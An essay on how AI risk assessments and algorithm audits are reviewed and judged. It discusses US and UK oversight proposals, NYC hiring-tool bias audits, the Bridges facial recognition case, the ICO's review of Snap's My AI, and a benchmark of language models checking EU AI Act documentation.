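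The latest American commitments do not solve that problem. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House published the hiring deadline only four weeks in advance, so companies will probably turn to auditors they already know.

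### Making review compulsory

On 18 November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, of legal powers to access models, and of powers to restrict or halt their use. The committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will get early access to new models, or that a company will act when the Institute's assessment differs from its own.

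The committee is right about this weakness, but a British law could not fully remove it. As the report acknowledges, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law. Britain could require an examination before a model goes on sale there, but some developers might then launch later in Britain. The United States has more leverage over its own companies, and Congress has three major proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

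| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary could block a model; models would have to meet government standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

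The experience in Gujarat makes it especially important whether the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would let developers choose and pay the verification organisation. If they did, the organisations would compete for the same few wealthy clients. Government evaluators do not need to win contracts, but they can also lose their independence. Someone who spends two years in a company's office may come to share its view of what is normal, or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators and banning them from working for the company for a time afterwards would reduce both dangers, though a long ban could deter the best candidates.

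There may also be too few qualified people. Suppose a proper review takes three specialists six weeks, or 18 weeks of work in total. If each works 45 weeks a year, reviewing 1,000 systems a year would require 400 specialists:

1,000 × 18 / 45 = 400

A regulator with only 40 reviewers could review one system in ten, chosen at random, and let providers assess the rest themselves. Every provider would have a reason to assess its systems properly, provided that the penalty for a false assessment far exceeded the money saved by writing one. The regulator should still review every system that could kill people or cut off their income, because a nine-in-ten chance of no review is too high for those systems.

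Companies also object that review delays useful products. Urgent repairs need not wait, because a reviewer can examine them afterwards. If the benefits agency postpones the new functions for six weeks, claimants can keep reporting changes to caseworkers. The agency's own tests are consistent with up to 250 wrong changes a month, or up to about 350 in six weeks, so the delay is worth accepting if the reviewer has a fair chance of finding what the team missed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, which is a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

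### A review arrangement for the benefits assistant

No law requires an outside review of the benefits assistant, so the agency has to design one itself. The review should happen before the assistant is allowed to change claims, and again whenever new tools or memory lead to a major reassessment.

| Choice | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Selection | The national audit office draws lots among approved reviewers, leaving out any that worked for the agency or the software company in the past two years |
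| Payment | A fixed fee from a fund to which all public bodies with similar systems contribute |
| Access | A working copy of the assistant with invented claims, real conversations without names, the hazard log, all change forms, and private talks with any employee |
| Questions | The reviewer searches for hazards independently, then checks the agency's estimates, safeguards and exclusions |
| Publication | The reviewer publishes the report after 30 days, with the agency's reply; the audit office settles disputes about what to remove |
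| After a serious finding | The function stays off until the senior official answers in writing; an official who overrules the reviewer must publish the reasons |

The order of the questions matters. If the reviewers read the agency's hazard log first, they will tend to think of the same hazards. Suppose they first list 25 hazards of their own, and 15 of these turn out to be among the 32 that the agency's two teams found. The formula for overlapping lists then gives an estimate of about 53 hazards:

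32 × 25 / 15 ≈ 53

Together, the agency and the reviewers would know of 42 hazards and would still be missing about 11. The number missing is probably higher, since both tend to notice the obvious hazards. The review team should therefore include a welfare adviser or a former claimant, who is likely to look for different hazards than a software specialist would.

The agency cannot grant all of this access by itself. Its contract with the software company has to let reviewers test the complete product, see the system prompt and question the engineers. The reviewers don't need the model's weights to find out whether the assistant misreads a lost Saturday shift, so the company can keep the weights secret. The agency should also tell its staff in writing that they may discuss anything about the assistant with the reviewers except claimants' identities, and that no manager may punish them for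 it.

A second reviewer, also chosen by lot, should repeat a random fifth of the first reviewer's checks on changes to claims. The first reviewer can earn a bonus for accurate counts but should never earn more for finding more faults, because that would reward exaggeration. At €120 an hour, three people working 40 hours a week for six weeks cost €86,400. If the re-checks add a fifth, the total is about €104,000, or less than half a cent for each of the year's 24 million conversations.

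If the audit office has no such scheme, the agency can still give up most of its control over the review. It could agree on a list of five reviewers with an organisation that represents claimants, then draw one name at random in that organisation's presence. Before the work starts, it could deposit the whole fee with a third party, which would pay the reviewer when the report is delivered, whatever its conclusion. The agency would still be paying for its own review, but it could no longer choose a lenient reviewer or withhold the money from a harsh one.

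## Judging a finished assessment

Most assessments never get a review like this one. A regulator, a buyer or a court usually receives a finished document and has to decide how far to trust it. Reading it in full shows whether it is complete, but the reader can judge whether it is adequate only by comparing it with the running system, past incidents, raw test results and documents about other products.

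### Six checks

The table shows six checks that a regulator could make on the benefits agency's assessment once the assistant has begun to change claims.

| Check | What the regulator does | What counts against the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the described system with the running one | Asks an engineer to show on screen what the assistant can read and change | The document describes an assistant that can only answer questions |
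| Look for known incidents | Collects ten incidents from complaints, appeals and similar services, then opens the hazard list | Several of them match no entry |
| Trace ratings to evidence | Picks severe harms with low ratings and asks for the data behind each | There are no data, or they come from an older version |
| Search for copied text | Compares the document with its previous version, the provider's material and other agencies' assessments | Passages about claimants match a document about another product |
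| Retest a sample | Holds 300 conversations in which the assistant changes an invented claim | Two or more changes are wrong |
| Ask what would have stopped the launch | Asks which limits the team set, and when | Nobody can name a result that would have delayed the launch |

The regulator should first compare the assessment with the running system, because this takes about an hour and can make the other checks unnecessary. If the assessment states that a wrong answer cannot alter a claim, but the assistant alters one while an engineer demonstrates it, every rating that relied on that statement needs redoing. The regulator should ask to see the system itself, since a written list of functions may come from the same outdated file as the assessment.

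The regulator should choose the incidents before reading the hazard list, or the list will influence the choice. If six of the ten match an entry, the best estimate is that the list covers 60% of such incidents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The list probably covers a smaller share of the hazards that have not hurt anyone yet, because hazards that have already caused incidents are the easiest to find. If an incident that matches no entry happened before the assessment, the team missed something it could have known, while a later one may show only that nobody has updated the list. A court deciding whether the agency was at fault has to distinguish the two cases.

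A rating without data may still be right. Before launch there are no data from real use, so the team can point to a pilot or a similar service, and to a plan for checking the rating later. Six months after launch, the agency has 12 million conversations to compare its estimates with, so an estimate that still rests on the launch tests needs a good explanation.

Copied text is a warning sign when it concerns something that differs between agencies, such as who the users are or how often an error occurs. It is fine for two agencies that use the same filter to describe it in the same words. Searching for copied text is quick and often finds some, as it did in the risk sections of model cards. Ratings that stay the same through several versions are also worth questioning, because the team may never have reconsidered them.

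A small retest can reveal that a claimed failure rate is far too low, although it cannot confirm that a low rate is correct. The agency's entry for wrong changes to claims gives an upper bound of 0.125%. At that rate, 300 conversations would contain about 0.4 errors on average, and the chance of two or more would be about 5%. If the true rate is 1%, eight times the bound, that chance rises to about 80%. The regulator should write its own conversations for this test.

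Asking what would have stopped the launch shows whether the assessment informed the decision or only justified it. A good answer is specific and was set before the results came in, for example that the new functions would stay off if more than one test change in 500 was wrong. A result that did cause a delay is an even better answer. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case could hardly have given either kind of answer.

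All this requires access. A buyer can demand it before signing the contract and a regulator may have the legal power to require it, but a court depends largely on the evidence the parties bring. If a company refuses the access needed to check a statement, the reader should mark that statement as unverified and decide as if it might be false.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio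 below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

For most employers, there is no document to judge. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one.

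Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, because the maximum fine comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more and a published audit could help someone bring one. Employers' freedom to decide whether their tools count may also explain why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8.

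In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The resulting 116 audits, from 44 reports, do badly on all six checks.

A reader can rarely tell whether an audit describes the tool the employer now uses. The researchers could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find which job the audit concerned. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from new software or from different applicants. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023.

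The audits also miss known kinds of incident. In 2023, the first American settlement over discrimination by hiring software concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 requires figures only on sex and race, so an audit of that system could have complied without mentioning age.

The evidence behind the figures is often weak. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. For another 9%, the researchers could not identify the type of data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group nearly the same result whatever the tool does, so even a biased tool would pass such an audit.

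Even when the data is real, the law lets auditors pool it from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. Two groups with equal shares above the median can have very different shares in the top tenth.

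In their search for copied text, Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits that different employers had published, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these audits, and nearly all concerned tools from the software company HireVue. Pooled data may explain the matches, and pooling is legal. But someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from the audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

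Outsiders could not retest the tools, but they could check the audits' arithmetic. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selected people beside it. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor compares each group with the one selected most often. The auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently.

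Finally, Local Law 144 lets employers use a tool whatever its audit finds. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and the law required nothing in response. This is consistent with the mostly high ratios that Wright and colleagues saw, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

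### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, which can change the result a great deal. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If x people are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

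The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit that it selected all of them. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known applicants from one group, and the most successful group has a rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. With 50 unknown applicants, the limits are:

45/150 = 0.30, which gives a ratio of 0.6

95/150 ≈ 0.63, which gives a ratio of 1.27

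The group could therefore be at a serious disadvantage or have a clear advantage, despite the reassuring 0.9. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the rest. If this group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, only ten of the 50 unknown ones belong to it, and the range is much narrower.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
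|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audits do | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All belong to this group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Ten belong to this group | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any number belong to this group, but the tool is known to have selected 20 of the 50 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

In audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the first assumption, that all these applicants belong to one group. Under the milder assumption, 28% could. Neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, but people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who state it, so the milder assumption could understate how many ratios fall below 0.8.

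The last row of the table shows an inexpensive improvement. Even when the employer doesn't know an applicant's race, it knows whether its tool selected them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown and report a range instead of a single ratio. The benefits agency could do the same if it compares error rates between groups of claimants and some claimants have not stated their group.

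### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the review's main result. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

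Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, and even confirmed violations would not show that a tool discriminates, because the law sets no limit for the ratios. But checking whether a company followed the rules for an audit is the easiest part of judging the audit, and the department apparently missed most of what a second reader noticed.

According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP has testified that it is not an expert in AI or discrimination and that it received no new resources for this work. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The low number of complaints therefore did not show that employers were following the law.

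Timko and Schmidt give a similar account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and has an interest in how the city enforces the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would finally let it compare a document with a running system. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive that keeps every old audit, which would make copied and outdated text much easier to find.

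### Facial recognition in South Wales

Courts have rarely had to decide whether an assessment of an AI system was good enough. One such case began when Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The police had used the cameras about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

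The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019. One of the two judges was Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the Nimrod inquiry. Under the test they set for data protection impact assessments, an organisation fails if it works from a basis that is "demonstrably false" or in a manner that is "clearly lacking". It can still make reasonable judgements that a court might disagree with.

Bridges won on appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), where the Court of Appeal found the impact assessment deficient for a fairly narrow legal reason. The police had written it on the basis that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. The court held that it did, because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The assessment therefore could not deal properly with the risks this freedom created. The judges called some other criticisms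 of the document unjustified, and did not consider its omission of racial bias, which fell outside the ground of appeal.

For anyone checking evidence, the more useful part of the judgment concerns public bodies' separate duty to consider how their policies affect equality. A police officer had examined 290 alerts from the system and seen no bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% were for people classed as white north European, almost the same share as among the correct alerts. The court found this insufficient because nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past the cameras.

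The officer's figures leave a total of about three false alerts among people not classed as white. Whether that suggests bias depends on the missing number, which is how many of these people walked past. In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000, if 1,500 people were not classed as white, the rate of false alerts was about 0.2% both for them and for white people. If there were only 300 of them, their rate was 1%, about five times that of white people. The police could not supply the number because the system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately to protect privacy. The court accepted this, but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing.

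The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the faces it used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their own duty. Having an officer check each match was not enough, because people also misidentify strangers. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police lost on this point because they had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent verification.

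A benefits agency that accepted a provider's secret test results would be in a similar position, though it might not face severe consequences. The court only declared that the police had not complied with the law, and both sides had agreed that no other remedy was required.

### Snap's My AI

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined the risk assessment for a chatbot in much more detail. Snap launched the chatbot, My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat users on 27 February 2023 and for all British users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17 before the general release.

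Snap dated its first data protection impact assessment three days before the launch and wrote three more versions by the end of May. According to *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, an article by the law firm Anthony Collins, even the fourth gave no basis for its ratings of likelihood and severity. All four versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as "accepted". British law requires an organisation that finds a high remaining risk to consult the ICO before it starts, and Snap had not done so.

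Snap said the rating was a mistake: its staff had concluded in February that the risk was medium, but somebody recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed in later versions. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, but noted that such an important error had survived four times in a process Snap described as rigorous. Whichever rating was right, nobody had properly checked the entry about the youngest users. Anyone comparing the versions would have questioned the rating within minutes.

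Snap initially declined to share its assessment with the regulator, calling it a "live document", and handed it over only after receiving a formal legal notice.

In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law. It proposed to order the company to stop using British users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November. It explained step by step which data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and examined the risks to teenagers separately. It also covered voice messages, which Snap had apparently added to the chatbot since the fourth version.

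The case ended in May 2024 without a penalty because by then Snap had done what the proposed order would have required. The final decision covers only compliance as of 22 November 2023, so it does not settle whether the chatbot had an adequate assessment during its first nine months. For most of that period, any British Snapchat user could try it.

This outcome can reasonably be defended, because the ICO wanted a proper assessment and got one sooner than it might have through a long dispute over a fine. But it also means that a company can launch with a poor assessment, wait for the regulator to object and then write a better one. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. Companies would have more reason to heed that warning if the ICO had also ruled on the version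 Snap relied on at launch.

Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about sharing personal details with its chatbot, My AI, than with a search engine. The ICO took no view on whether this was reasonable, but was satisfied that Snap had considered the question and written down its answer. A company could pass this test with a thorough argument for a false conclusion. A regulator that wants to judge accuracy has to ask for evidence such as a sample of real conversations, which would have shown how often users told My AI about their health or sexuality.

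### What automated checking can do

Reading every assessment closely takes more time than most regulators have, and language models can do part of the work. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document shows compliance with the EU AI Act. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and steered two-thirds of them towards violating a particular article of the Act. Three people with legal training, and then ten models, scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied.

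Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median human score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on only 2%, so a regulator using it would have accepted many documents that lawyers doubted. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made it agree less with the experts on the other measures. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard, because the experts sometimes disagreed with each other, as when they gave one excerpt about credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5.

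A regulator could use such a model to look for missing sections, contradictions, ratings without a source and copied passages in every assessment it receives. But the models and lawyers in the experiment read only descriptions of fictional systems. Their agreement shows that a model can read a document much as a lawyer does, and a high score means only that the document describes a compliant system.

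Suppose the benefits agency's assessment states that claimants confirm their monthly earnings before the assistant saves a change. A model would rightly give this a good score. If an engineer removes the confirmation a week later, the text and the score stay the same while the assistant starts saving wrong figures. A better model could not detect the removal either, because the document doesn't mention it.

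Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result. A provider with access to the regulator's model could rewrite a paragraph until the score rises, which is far easier than repairing the product. The regulator should therefore retest the lowest-scoring systems and a random sample of the highest-scoring ones.

Language models can do more for a regulator if they can use the system itself. An AI agent with a test account could hold the 300 conversations about invented claims, then compare each entry in a copy of the claims database with what the invented claimant reported. A caseworker would need to examine the mismatches and a sample of the matches, because the agent, like the assistant, can misread a lost Saturday shift.
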